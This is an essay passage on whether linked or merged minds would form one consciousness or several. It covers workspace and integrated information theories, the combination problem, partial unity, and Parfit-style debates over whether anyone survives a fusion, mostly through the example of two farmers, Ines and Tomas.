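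The two brains would share one workspace if their contents competed for the same broadcast, and whatever won became available to memory, speech and planning in both. An experimenter could test for this using a known limit on attention. People who see two targets in quick succession often miss the second. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, note that people tend either to notice the second target or to miss it entirely. The experimenter could show Ines the first target and Tomas the second a fraction of a second later. If he missed his only when she had just noticed hers, the two brains would probably share a bottleneck. That would be evidence of one workspace, but not proof, because two workspaces might also interfere with each other.

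With a moderately wide link, alarms could reach both brains while idle thoughts stay in one. The idea of a broadcast doesn't determine how much two networks must share to count as one, so for a while there might be no exact number of minds.

### A threshold at which two minds become one

Integrated information theory gives an exact answer. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) start from features they think every experience has, including being unified and having definite contents. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be unified and definite.

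The theory measures a system's unity by how much a cut at its weakest point would change the system's power to affect its own states. This amount is called integrated information, written Φ (phi), and it is zero if some cut would make no difference. The theory considers cuts in each direction separately, so Φ can be above zero only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by it. A link that ran only from Tomas's brain to Ines's could therefore never merge them, however wide it was. There would be no connections from her brain to his, so a cut in that direction would change nothing and the pair's Φ would be zero.

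Under integrated information theory (IIT), a two-way conversation gives the pair some integrated information (Φ), but the exclusion rule prevents them from being a third mind. Of any overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the current version, applies this rule repeatedly, first selecting the system with the highest Φ, then the highest of those that don't overlap with it, and so on.

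Tononi and Koch illustrate this with a simple model of connected brain areas. When the connections are strong, the areas form one system with a Φ of 10.56. Some noise in the connections lowers this to 3.22. With more noise, the model breaks up into five small systems with a Φ of 0.19 each. They still interact, so the whole has a Φ of 0.03, but it is not conscious because its parts have a higher Φ. If the connections grew stronger instead, five minds would merge into one.

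In an endnote, Tononi and Koch apply this to two people who are talking. They imagine a future device that directly connects the two brains and steadily strengthens their effect on each other. Once the Φ of the pair exceeded that of each brain, a new "Über-mind" would replace both individual minds. Koch returned to the idea in his book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, and GeekWire quotes a passage in which the new mind extends "across two brains and four cortical hemispheres".

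Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose Ines's brain has a Φ of 10, Tomas's has a Φ of 8, and, for simplicity, the link doesn't change either value.

| Link | Φ of the pair | Conscious with the exclusion rule | Conscious without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.1 | Ines and Tomas | Ines, Tomas and, very faintly, the pair |
| Narrow two-way bridge | 6 | Ines and Tomas | Ines, Tomas and the pair |
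| Wide two-way bridge | 9 | Ines and Tomas | Ines, Tomas and the pair |
| Slightly wider bridge | 10.1 | Only the pair | Ines, Tomas and the pair |

At 9, the pair has more integrated information than Tomas but less than Ines. The rule picks Ines first, which excludes the pair because it includes her brain. Tomas doesn't overlap with Ines, so he remains conscious. The two minds become one only when the pair's value exceeds Ines's value of 10.

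The system with the highest Φ needn't be a whole brain or the whole pair. If Ines's brain together with Tomas's visual areas had a Φ of 10.5 while the pair was still at 9, that combination would be the first conscious system. The rest of Tomas's brain might support a smaller mind of its own.

The change at the threshold would be sudden, but the farmers' behaviour might stay almost the same. Strengthening the bridge enough to raise the pair from 9.9 to 10.1 might make them only a little better at comparing notes. The gate would open at the same hours, and an observer could not tell that one mind had replaced two.

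### Minds within minds

Tononi and Koch defend exclusion on grounds of simplicity. If a neuron's effects already belong to one conscious system, assigning them to a second would count the same causes twice. This is a good reason not to add a group mind to an explanation that works without one. But the question here is whether a group has experiences, and counting causes may not answer it. A description can also include both a crowd's movements and the people in it without counting causes twice.

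The exclusion rule also has an odd consequence for large groups. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017) considers a participatory democracy whose members interact more and more closely. If the group's Φ ever rose above that of its members, they would all suddenly become unconscious, even though they might go on debating and voting. The paper suggests developing a version of the theory that weakens or drops the rule.

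Without the rule, a group mind and its members could all be conscious at once, as the last column of the table shows. Schwitzgebel's conscious United States would be an example. But dropping the rule completely would imply a huge number of minds. Ten units can form 1,023 groups, counting single units, and many of these could have some integrated information. Ines's brain without one of its neurons would be another conscious mind, almost identical to hers. A weaker rule might let a group and its members both be conscious while excluding such near-duplicates, but its cutoff would need a justification.

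The views therefore disagree most about a wide link. If exclusion holds, Ines and Tomas would each lose their separate consciousness when the joint one appeared; otherwise, they could keep their own and help form a third. On workspace theory, they might pass through a stage when the number of minds was unclear.

### What the 2025 tests found

Ferrante and colleagues tested workspace theory and integrated information theory against each other. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count against their own theory, while neutral teams collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

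Workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. From activity there, the researchers could tell whether a person was looking at a face or an object, but not which particular face or object it was. They found little or no sign of which way a face was turned, although the participants could see this clearly. The theory also predicted a second ignition when the picture vanished, because the person's experience changes at that moment. In the main analysis, none of 655 electrodes in prefrontal areas recorded the predicted responses both when the picture appeared and when it vanished.

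Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last for as long as the picture was shown, and some electrodes there recorded this. They also predicted that areas in that region would stay synchronised the whole time, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. This is a problem for the theory because it explains consciousness by how a network's parts are connected.

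The results challenge both theories but don't settle how many minds two linked brains would have. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment tested claims about where and when conscious activity occurs in the brain, because the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly. Supporters could revise those claims and keep the core. Every participant had an intact brain and presumably one consciousness, so the experiment didn't test whether a larger system can exclude its parts.

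Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also point out that several theories make the same predictions about the prefrontal cortex or the back of the brain, so a failed prediction can count against a whole group of theories without favouring any one of them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Those experiments could improve the evidence about how a brain produces consciousness, but applying either theory to two brains would still take an extra step.

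A closer test would be to weaken a link gradually. Tononi and Koch predict that if traffic between a person's hemispheres gradually fell, one consciousness would suddenly split into two. They treat it as established that split-brain patients have two minds, which other researchers dispute. Even if surgeons could safely reduce the traffic by cooling the bridge between the hemispheres, the result might be ambiguous. The patient would probably get gradually worse at comparing things on the left and right, regardless of when the split occurred. After the split, the hemisphere that controls speech might report that nothing had changed.

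### One goal, but how many streams of experience?

Wei Dai's merged AI would be one agent, but the number of streams of experience in it would depend on how its builders constructed it.

Suppose the agent consists of a thousand local centres that all serve the same goal. Each is densely connected internally and regularly sends the others summaries of everything it learns. Under the exclusion rule, there could be a thousand conscious minds, because each centre is more integrated than the whole. Workspace theory would probably also imply a thousand if each centre had its own broadcast. If the builders replaced the summaries with fast two-way links and a single broadcast, there might be only one mind, even though the agent's goal and knowledge would be the same.

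The agent might also have no experience. According to Tononi and Koch, a purely feed-forward network, in which signals pass from one layer to the next and never return, has a Φ of zero. Yet for a limited number of steps, such a network can approximate the behaviour of any network with feedback. On their view, two agents could therefore give the same answers within that limit even though only one was conscious.

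Tononi and Koch also suspect that an ordinary digital computer would break up into many tiny systems with hardly any experience, whatever program it ran. If so, combining two programs on such a computer would not create a rich joint consciousness. Functionalists disagree because they think consciousness depends on what a system's parts do and how they work together, not on what the parts are made of. In their view, a program with the right organisation could be conscious on the same computer.

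Integrated information (Φ) can also be high in something that isn't an agent. Aaronson objects in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that a flat grid of simple logic gates would have a Φ of roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a large enough grid would have a high Φ despite doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepts that such a grid is conscious. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt integrated information theory, but anyone who accepts the theory can't use intelligent behaviour to count minds.

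The benefits that Dai expects from merging, such as less policing and no hidden information, would be the same in all these cases. They are therefore reasons to merge goals, but not by themselves reasons to merge experience. Agents that cared only about results would choose the working design that used the fewest resources, and the number of minds would be a side effect of that choice.

### What could a joint consciousness add?

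Joint consciousness might still improve performance if the processes that produce it were useful. According to workspace theory, a broadcast lets a brain apply any of its knowledge to any problem. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige write that the theory's supporters see this flexibility as the purpose of broadcasting. A joint workspace would give the physicist and the economist a chance to notice a connection that neither could have known to ask about.

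But a workspace handles one thing at a time. Suppose each farmer can deal with 10 problems an hour, so that separately they deal with 20. A joint workspace that was no faster would deal with only 10, so it would be worthwhile only if solving a problem with both farmers' knowledge was worth more than twice as much as solving it with one's. The farmers might do best to keep two workspaces and join them only for problems that neither could solve alone.

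Integration can also save hardware. Tononi and Koch describe computer simulations in which simple creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes. The better adapted a creature was, the more integrated information it had. When parts and connections are limited, an integrated brain can use each part for more jobs. A feed-forward network would generally need many more parts to behave the same way. If integrated information theory is right, agents short of hardware might therefore become jointly conscious as a by-product of an efficient design. They would have less reason to build themselves that way if they had plenty of hardware.

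Groups of people can benefit from integration too. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* reports that four-person teams with a higher Φ did better on a range of tasks, and groups of Wikipedia editors with a higher Φ wrote better articles. These are correlations, so good teams may just interact more. Team members communicated in ordinary ways and presumably remained separate conscious people, so whatever they gained did not require a joint consciousness.

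Supramodular interaction theory, which Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige discuss, proposes that conscious states allow otherwise separate systems to influence each other when they compete for the same muscles. When a swimmer holds her breath, for example, both the urge to breathe and the decision not to are conscious. If the theory is right, two minds controlling one body might need a joint consciousness to settle such conflicts. However, critics question whether muscles have this special role, and the brain can also choose between competing actions without consciousness. Ines and Tomas each have a body, so they would have little use for this benefit.

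A joint consciousness might help them more with setting the weights in a merger, since their utilities have no common scale. Someone who felt both Ines's fear of a flood and Tomas's worry about his trees might compare them directly, as one person can compare a headache with hunger. But feelings can be a poor guide to what matters, and the merged agent could also make decisions using an agreed exchange rate. The farmers would have a stronger reason to merge their experiences if they wanted shared experience for its own sake. Tomas can tell Ines how much his trees matter to him, and a merged agent can give that the right weight, but she still wouldn't feel what it is like to fear losing them.

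## Can two subjects become one, or share an experience?

For Ines to feel Tomas's fear for his trees, the fear must become hers or she must become part of whoever feels it. This could happen in three ways. In fusion, Ines and Tomas cease to exist as subjects, and one new subject feels both the cold water and the fear. In combination, both remain and together make up a third subject that feels the cold and the fear at once. In experience-sharing, both remain and a single fear belongs to both, as one dog can belong to two people.

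Combination and experience-sharing can occur together, since the third subject might have the very same cold that Ines has. Fusion and combination are easier to confuse. *Combining Minds* (Roelofs, 2015), a philosophical defence of the idea that minds can have other minds as parts, reserves "combination" for cases where the parts exist at the same time as the whole and fully explain what it is like. In fusion, the earlier subjects may explain the later one, but they are not parts of it.

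### Why a hundred feelings might not make another

The combination problem is the difficulty of explaining how subjects could make up a larger subject. Philosophers discuss it mostly in connection with panpsychism, the view that all matter has mental properties of some kind. Panpsychists who attribute tiny minds to particles have to explain how these add up to a human mind. Anyone who thinks two people could be parts of one larger mind faces the same problem.

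William James raised it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in two passages that Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023), in *Fusions of Consciousness*, quote before offering a mathematical answer. James imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each one thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. He says the same of a hundred feelings packed together. His argument runs roughly as follows:

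1. Each feeling is closed off from the others and includes no awareness of them.
2. Putting feelings together leaves each one as it was.
3. A feeling that belonged to the whole group would therefore be a hundred-and-first feeling, distinct from all the others.
4. Nobody could deduce that feeling from the original hundred.

So feelings placed together do not add up to a further feeling.

James allows that a hundred feelings might, by some "curious physical law", cause another one to appear. If linking two brains produced a new joint feeling, that would not refute his argument, because he denies only that the new feeling would consist of the old ones.

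The argument is weak where it claims that putting feelings together leaves them unchanged. Standing twelve men in a row doesn't connect their thoughts. But Ines feels the cold and hears the river together, so experiences can be related much more closely than the men's thoughts are. The example of the twelve men doesn't show that two people's experiences could never be related this closely.

### Can one point of view contain another?

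Coleman (2014), in *The Real Combination Problem*, tries to show that combining subjects is incoherent, not just hard to explain. He doesn't object to combining the contents of experience. Red and blue paint mix to make purple, and the flavours of a meal blend, so a larger mind might blend what two smaller ones experience. But a subject is also a point of view to which these contents appear.

Coleman's model of combination is a water molecule. The hydrogen and oxygen atoms change when they bond, but they continue to exist, and the molecule's electrical properties result from theirs. He asks whether two subjects could combine in this way if one, Red, experienced only red and the other, Blue, experienced only blue.

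1. Things combine only if they survive as parts of the whole and contribute to its nature.
2. A point of view exists wholly or not at all, so it cannot contribute a fraction of itself.
3. If only one point of view is left, at least one of the originals has gone.
4. If only the original two are left, they have not formed a larger subject.
5. If a third subject appears and experiences both colours, its point of view doesn't contain the other two. Red experiences red and nothing else, Blue experiences blue and nothing else, and the third subject does neither.

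So subjects cannot combine.

Coleman also tests whether Red's point of view is part of the third subject by imagining Red removed. Taking a hydrogen atom out of a water molecule destroys the molecule. But if Red vanished and the redness somehow stayed, the third subject would notice no difference, so Red's point of view was never part of it. If the redness went too, the third subject would lose some colour, but it would lose just as much if Red survived and stopped experiencing anything.

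The test is convincing only if a point of view is something more than the subject's experiences. If Red is only a bundle of experiences, it has nothing left to contribute once it has contributed the redness. Coleman argues that subjects are separate points of view on the world, but someone who starts with the bundle view can reasonably reject that argument.

His objection to fusion is instead that the new subject would be an unexplained novelty. When gold ingots melt into one lump, the lump's mass is no surprise, because masses add. But nothing about two private points of view would lead anyone to expect a single new one. This is a problem for panpsychists, who adopt their view largely to avoid such novelties. It doesn't rule out fusion by surgery, though, since linking Ines's and Tomas's brains might fuse them even if nobody could explain why.

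### Unity between two subjects

When Ines feels the cold and hears the river, both experiences belong to her, and she has them together. Philosophers have often asked whether experiences could belong to one subject without being unified. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, asks the reverse, whether experiences could be unified without belonging to one subject. In "between-subjects unity", Ines would feel the cold and Tomas would feel the fear, yet their experiences would form a single experiential whole. This could be the relation that James's twelve men lack. Roelofs answers three arguments that between-subjects unity is impossible.

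The argument from subsumption relies on the idea that an experience can't have two owners:

1. If the cold and the fear are unified, some larger experience includes both.
2. Every experience has a subject, so somebody has the larger experience, and with it both the cold and the fear.
3. No experience can belong to more than one subject.
4. The subject of the larger experience must therefore be Ines, because it has her cold, and also Tomas, because it has his fear.

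So Ines and Tomas would have to be one and the same subject.

Roelofs replies that subjects can share an experience if one is part of the other or they have a part in common. A scratch on a car's roof is also a scratch on the car, but there is only one scratch. If a person's head, torso and four limbs weigh 10 kilograms each, the scale shows 60 kilograms, not 120, because the person's weight is the weight of the parts. Similarly, if Ines and Tomas together made up a further subject, it could have the same feeling of cold that Ines has and the same fear that Tomas has.

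This removes the contradiction and keeps most of what people mean when they call experience private, since no outsider could have Ines's feeling of cold. It is less clear whether experiences behave like scratches and weights, and integrated information theory's exclusion rule doesn't allow one conscious subject inside another. Roelofs is also willing to keep the ban on sharing between subjects that don't overlap. If Ines and Tomas have no part in common, the pair feels the cold and the fear together, but Ines still doesn't feel Tomas's fear. For one fear to belong to both, they would probably have to share some of the tissue that produces it, as the Hogan twins may do with pain.

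The argument from interdependence starts from the way experiences affect each other, as when a mood changes how a sensation feels. It assumes that all unified experiences affect each other in this way, and that an experience that felt different would be a different experience.

1. If Ines's cold is unified with Tomas's fear, the fear affects how the cold feels.
2. Ines doesn't have the fear, so her cold feels as it would without it.
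3. One experience can't feel both ways.

So experiences of different subjects can't be unified.

Roelofs points out that nothing supports the claim that Ines's sensation of cold feels as it would without the fear. The argument assumed that how an experience feels depends on what it is unified with, not on what else its subject experiences. A fear that Ines doesn't feel could therefore change how her cold feels. This is the most successful of the three answers, because the contradiction disappears once we distinguish between two experiences being unified and their belonging to the same subject.

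It also helps against Coleman. After combining, Red might still experience no blue, but that is different from experiencing red as all there is. Coleman anticipates the reply that combining might change the parts, perhaps so that Red, Blue and the third subject all experience purple. He says there would then be three experiences of purple, and that we can't imagine one of them as made up of the other two. Roelofs accepts that there would be three perspectives but finds no argument that the third couldn't include the others. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what each finds conceivable.

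The argument from unimaginability is that nobody can imagine what between-subjects unity would be like for one of the subjects. If Ines can't imagine having an experience that is unified with one she lacks, perhaps the phrase "between-subjects unity" has no meaning.

Roelofs compares unity between two people's experiences to looking at a coffee cup. Ines sees only the front, but she sees it as the front of something that also has a back. The back is in a way present to her, although she is aware of not seeing it. People can be aware of each other's feelings like this too, as when someone sees anger in a face without working it out or feeling angry. If Ines's feeling of cold were unified with Tomas's fear, it might strike her as one side of something whose other side was hidden from her. The nearest familiar case may be a teacher or parent whose reactions a person can't help imagining. But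 this is only a sort of simulation, which could continue after the teacher or parent had died. Real unity would require information to flow from the other person's experience at the time.

This gives Ines something to imagine, but it only partly succeeds, because an implant could presumably give her the same sense of a hidden other side when nobody was there. Roelofs accepts that describing how the unity would seem doesn't explain what it consists in, which might include causal links between the two experiences. The 2016 paper therefore makes a good case that unity between subjects is possible, but it doesn't show which links, if any, would produce it.

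### A mathematical model of fusion

Hoffman and colleagues use equations to try to show how subjects combine and fuse. They assume that consciousness is fundamental, and that space, time and brains are only the form in which it appears to us. In their theory, a conscious agent has a set of possible experiences and a set of possible actions, and its world is a network of conscious agents. The state of the world determines the probability of each experience, the experience determines the probability of each action, and the action determines the probability of each new state of the world. Each of these three sets of probabilities can be written as a table, and multiplying the tables gives the probability that each experience will follow the present one.

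Take one agent that can experience only red and another that can experience only green. Their combination has this table, where *x* is the chance that green follows red and *y* the chance that red follows green:

| | Red next | Green next |
|---|---|---|
| Red now | 1 − x | x |
| Green now | y | 1 − y |

If *x* and *y* are both zero, the two agents don't interact. If *x* + *y* = 1, the rows are identical, so the present experience doesn't affect the next. Hoffman and colleagues interpret this as fusion, in which a simpler agent appears, with one new experience replacing red and green.

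Suppose *x* is 0.2 and *y* is 0.3. The chance that red comes next is then 0.8 after red and 0.3 after green. Two steps ahead, the chances of red are 0.70 and 0.45, and four steps ahead they are about 0.63 and 0.56. Both approach 0.6, and the gap between them halves at every step but never closes. In this example, the agents approach fusion as a limit, and there is no particular moment at which they fuse.

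The model includes proofs that two agents side by side satisfy the theory's definition of a single agent, and that the possible fusions of two agents form a line, those of three agents a triangle, and so on. But Hoffman and colleagues take it as an axiom, for now, that agents can combine with any values of *x* and *y*. They conjecture that the axiom will prove unnecessary. They say the theory doesn't yet specify how an agent's possible experiences become actual ones.

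The argument depends mostly on these assumptions. The theory defines any collection of agents as itself an agent, even if its members never interact, so two strangers on different continents would count as one agent. James would ask why anybody should think the pair had an experience of its own. The interpretation of identical rows is also doubtful. The same table could describe the weather in the valley, with "dry" and "wet" in place of "red" and "green". Identical rows would then mean that this week's weather gave no clue to next week's, but nobody would say that dry and wet weather had fused.

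The proof also doesn't match the table, because it pairs the two agents' experiences into one experience of red with green, while the table treats red and green as alternatives that follow one another. Coleman rules out successive experiences of this kind, since a subject that experienced only blue and then only red would not have both points of view at once.

### When experiences are only partly unified

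So far, two experiences have either belonged to one unified consciousness or to two. There may be something in between. Suppose a bridge of tissue joins only the parts of the farmers' brains that deal with hearing, and consider three experiences:

- A is the cold on Ines's hands.
- B is the roar of the river, which the shared tissue produces.
- C is Tomas's fear for his trees.

Two experiences are unified when someone has them together. Suppose one experience of hearing the river is unified with a feeling of cold and also with a feeling of fear, but nobody feels the cold and the fear together. Philosophers call this partial unity. It requires that two experiences can each be unified with a third without being unified with each other, just as two houses can each be within a mile of a mill but nearly two miles apart.

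The philosopher Susan Hurley considered a case based on a real split-brain patient, who could easily indicate that a number on the right was higher than one on the left. *Issues of Unity and Objectivity* (1994) describes the case with the digits 6 and 7. The patient might be aware of the 6 together with the fact that the number on the right is higher, and aware of that fact together with the 7, but never aware of the 6 and the 7 together. The psychologist Anthony Marcel asks whether we can learn anything about consciousness from the experiment, since the patient could have compared the numbers unconsciously. Hurley thought the ease of the patient's answers was evidence against an unconscious comparison, but not conclusive evidence.

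Machines might provide clearer cases. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* imagines a robot with partly connected subsystems. Its experience of some trees is unified with a feeling of dampness, and that feeling is unified with some memories, but the experience of the trees is not unified with the memories.

There are three ways to count the subjects in the farmers' case:

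| Interpretation | What each subject experiences | Number of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Two subjects share one sound | A with B; B with C | 2 |
| One subject is partly disunified | A, B and C, but never A with C | 1 |
| Each farmer has a separate sound | A with one sound; C with another just like it | 2 |

The last interpretation avoids partial unity, but it implies that the shared tissue would produce one sound if it were connected only to Ines and two if it were also connected to Tomas, even though the tissue itself might be doing exactly the same thing.

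Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, raise a problem for both two-subject interpretations. They imagine 200 robots that each have 999,999 experiences from a shared processor and one of their own, such as a faint circle at the edge of vision. A switch turns off the 200 private experiences. If the robots then become one mind, a prankster could flip the number of minds back and forth between 200 and one while hardly changing what anyone experiences. If they remain 200 minds, nothing in their experience distinguishes them. Roelofs could answer that the robots are still different physical things with a part in common, as two houses can share a wall. But then the facts about experience alone don't determine how many subjects there are.

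### Must the number of subjects be a whole number?

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that sometimes no whole number is the correct count of subjects. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another, and compare two pairs of aliens. In the first pair, each alien has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, so they are plausibly two subjects. The second pair share a million experiences and differ only in whether a dot at the edge of vision is green or red, so they are plausibly one slightly disunified subject.

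If the first pair's brains slowly grew together until they were like the second pair's, the proportion of each alien's experiences that the other shares would rise from about one in a million to nearly all. No proportion stands out as the point where two subjects become one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that in the middle of this process, the aliens are neither clearly one subject nor clearly two.

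They make a more general argument about joining any two conscious brains one connection at a time. Either the number of subjects never changes, or there were never any subjects, or the number changes suddenly at one connection, or it changes gradually. Roelofs accepts that the number never changes, but only by holding that every collection of things is a conscious subject. Few people will accept this view, or the view that there are no subjects. A sudden change would mean that one tiny connection made the difference between one subject and two. Even changes that seem sudden, such as water freezing or a beam snapping, have intermediate stages when examined closely.

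The argument is persuasive if consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain broadcasts information. It won't convince supporters of integrated information theory, which always gives a whole number of subjects and allows for sudden changes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find such sharp lines implausible, but that doesn't rule them out.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two ways a count of subjects might not be a whole number. It could be intermediate, such as exactly 0.36, or indeterminate, with several answers equally good. They also describe an AI made up of an orbiting computer and 200 robots, connected just closely enough that it falls somewhere between one subject and 201. Calling it 101 subjects would be misleading, because it is nothing like 101 people. It may be better to map how its parts cluster than to count them, as one would with a complicated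 bank of clouds.

Many people will object that they can't imagine partial unity. If they try to picture the cold with the river, and the river with the fear, they end up picturing the cold and the fear together as well. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this is bound to happen, because they are using a unified imagination to picture something that isn't unified. A creature whose own mind was partly unified might have no trouble. The reply is fair, but it only shows that failing to imagine partial unity is weak evidence against it, and gives no evidence that partial unity ever occurs.

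A more serious objection starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that nothing at the most basic level of reality is vague. If phenomenal unity is part of that level, two experiences must be either definitely unified or definitely not. This would rule out some of the cases that Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider, in which the unity itself is indeterminate. It would not rule out the case of A, B and C, because it is definite which of them are unified. Only the number of subjects is unclear, and that may be because the word "subject" was never meant for such cases. Nobody in the valley feels the cold water and the fear for the trees together, whether the farmers count as one subject or two.

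## Would anyone survive a merger, and should they agree to it?

Before agreeing to merge, Ines and Tomas would each want to know whether they would survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this question may have no yes-or-no answer, and that people could still make a sensible decision without one.

### One person with two pasts

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines two people who come together and lose consciousness while their bodies grow into one. One person then wakes up.

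The person who results from a fusion seems to remember both lives. Strictly speaking, people can remember only their own experiences, so Parfit calls these quasi-memories. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and her apparent memory depends on that experience in the same way an ordinary memory does. If the farmers fused, the person who woke up would quasi-remember both planting the rice and pruning the trees. Fusion need not destroy any of the farmers' memories.

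Desires and plans are harder to combine. In Parfit's example, he likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, while the other person likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The resulting person can have both tastes and make both trips. But Parfit hates red hair and votes Labour, while the other person loves red hair and votes Conservative. Opposite desires of equal strength cancel out, so the resulting person is a floating voter who doesn't care about red hair. If one desire is stronger, it survives in a weaker form. A weighted sum of utilities works similarly. If Tomas wanted exactly the opposite of what Ines wanted, a merged agent that gave them equal weight would not care what happened.

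The new person can't be identical to both farmers, because they were two different people, and nothing makes that person Ines rather than Tomas. When Parfit returned to fusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he concluded that the new person is best described as neither of the originals.

Parfit thinks this need not be as bad as one death, even though it sounds like two. Suppose Ines divided like an amoeba into two people, each with her memories, character and plans. They can't both be Ines, since there are two of them, yet nothing that makes death bad would have happened to her. Parfit infers that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the action that carries it out. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these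 links. Because connectedness comes in degrees, survival in the sense that matters can too.

Two comparisons make fusion seem less like death. Like fusion, some treatments change people's character or desires. Many people welcome them, and Parfit thinks only the very self-satisfied would regard such changes as fatal. Someone about to fuse also has as much control over what the new person will do as someone about to marry has over what the couple will do. People could choose a fusion partner as carefully as a spouse, perhaps after a "trial fusion" to check that their characters and plans were compatible.

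Parfit thinks the value of a fusion to Ines would depend on how closely she was connected to the new person and on what she thought of that person's features, so he rejects the idea that keeping half of one's connections is half as good as surviving. "Fusions, like marriages," he writes, "could be either great successes, or disasters." If hypnosis rid Parfit of his laziness, his fear of flying and all his memories of a wretched life, he would have fewer connections to his future self but would be glad of the change. But if socialism and Wagner's music were all that gave his life meaning, fusing with a Conservative who hated Wagner might be nearly as bad as death.

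Ines might approve of every change and still ask whether she would be there to enjoy it. Parfit can't promise her that, and he makes fusion seem less bad partly by making ordinary survival seem less valuable. He observes that when someone we love is about to suffer, we are distressed but don't anticipate feeling the pain ourselves. If survival is only a matter of connectedness and continuity, perhaps nobody should anticipate even their own future pain. Parfit found no argument that refuted either the extreme view that people would then have no special reason to care about their own futures, or the more moderate view that they would.

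In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) describe a sudden merger as a kind of death if it breaks many of a person's links to her past. A gradual merger may only spread that loss over time. Suppose 90% of Ines's links survive each year. After ten years, about 35% of them remain (0.9¹⁰). A sudden merger that kept 35% would leave her just as closely connected to the final person.

Parfit makes a similar point with imaginary people who reproduce by dividing. An unbroken chain connects the first, Eve, to the fiftieth, Quinquagesima, who may have none of the features that made Eve different from everyone else. Ordinary ageing can have this effect too, since few seventy-year-olds are still carrying out their childhood plans. A slow merger might therefore be no worse than growing old, and Ines could stop it halfway.

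### One body, one agent

Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, accepts for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, but argues that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one person. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither half would achieve anything. You are one agent at any moment because you have to act and have only one body to act with.

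To deliberate, you also have to choose among your desires for reasons, rather than wait to see which one wins, so you have to identify with some way of choosing. Most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, takes years, so this way of choosing has to extend into the future. Korsgaard argues that you are one continuing person "because you have one life to lead", which reverses the usual explanation that you lead one continuing life because you are one person.

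Parfit's fusion leaves only one body, so on this argument the new person would need a single way of choosing, whatever the two originals had wanted. Two linked people who kept their own bodies would have less need for this. Ines could open the gate while Tomas pruned his trees, and neither would need the other's agreement to move an arm. Korsgaard accepts that agents come in different sizes and that two people who communicate can become a single agent for a particular activity. The farmers could therefore act as one agent in decisions about the river and remain separate agents in everything else.

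Tim Christie defends the separateness of persons on biological grounds. According to *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), he thinks Parfit may be right that separateness is not a deep metaphysical fact. But he argues that any morality meant for humans must still give it weight, because each human has a particular history, is a physically separate organism, and can plan for their own future.

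To show how much depends on these facts, Christie imagines a species called the mergers. Whenever two unattached mergers meet, they shake hands by reflex and their hands fuse for several years. If someone tickles the shared hand, both laugh. Each keeps their own desires and can thwart the other's movements. A merger needs the other's help to keep a promise, and nobody can imprison a guilty merger without also imprisoning an innocent one. Christie then imagines a collective whose members share every memory, pain and intention. He finds it hard to say what morality would be like for them, but individual bodies would probably matter only in the way that cells matter in our bodies.

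These cases show that many current rules depend on people being separate, but not that people ought to stay separate. If humans never slept, the rules about working hours and noise would also have to change a great deal, but that is no reason to refuse a drug that made sleep unnecessary. Philosophical Disquisitions adds that conjoined twins already live somewhat like merged people, and that their cases have stretched ordinary morality without overturning it.

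Danaher and Petersen answer that Korsgaard's and Christie's arguments depend on present technology. Korsgaard herself says that the human body is the basic kind of agent only as things stand. She also thinks that a mere possibility makes no difference to people who must act and live now. Both points can be right. Her argument gives Ines a good reason to think of herself as one agent today, but it doesn't give her a reason to refuse a working link if somebody built one.

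Danaher and Petersen also point to people who seem not to feel bound to a single lasting self, such as many Buddhists and the philosopher Galen Strawson, who experiences himself as a succession of short-lived selves. This reply is weaker, because Korsgaard's argument is about acting, not about how people feel, and Strawson's successive selves still have to act with the same body.

### Four reasons to join

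Showing that a merger is possible, or that it isn't death, doesn't give anyone a reason to want one. Danaher and Petersen offer four reasons. They claim only that the gains from joining a hivemind could make up for the losses, not that joining would preserve everything people now value. No way of life does that; a devoted parent, for example, may give up some success at work.

The most personal of these gains is intimacy. Even lovers have a barrier between their minds, and a shared field of experience would remove it. But intimacy may require two people. If Ines and Tomas became one, neither would have anyone left to be close to. Danaher and Petersen reply that a partial merger could keep some sense of individuality, and that even in a full merger, the wish for intimacy is a wish to dissolve boundaries, with no obvious stopping point. The first reply is better, and it makes intimacy a good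 reason to merge partially. The second is weaker because wanting to reduce the boundaries between people doesn't imply wanting to remove them entirely, just as a hungry man who wants to reduce his hunger doesn't necessarily want never to have an appetite again.

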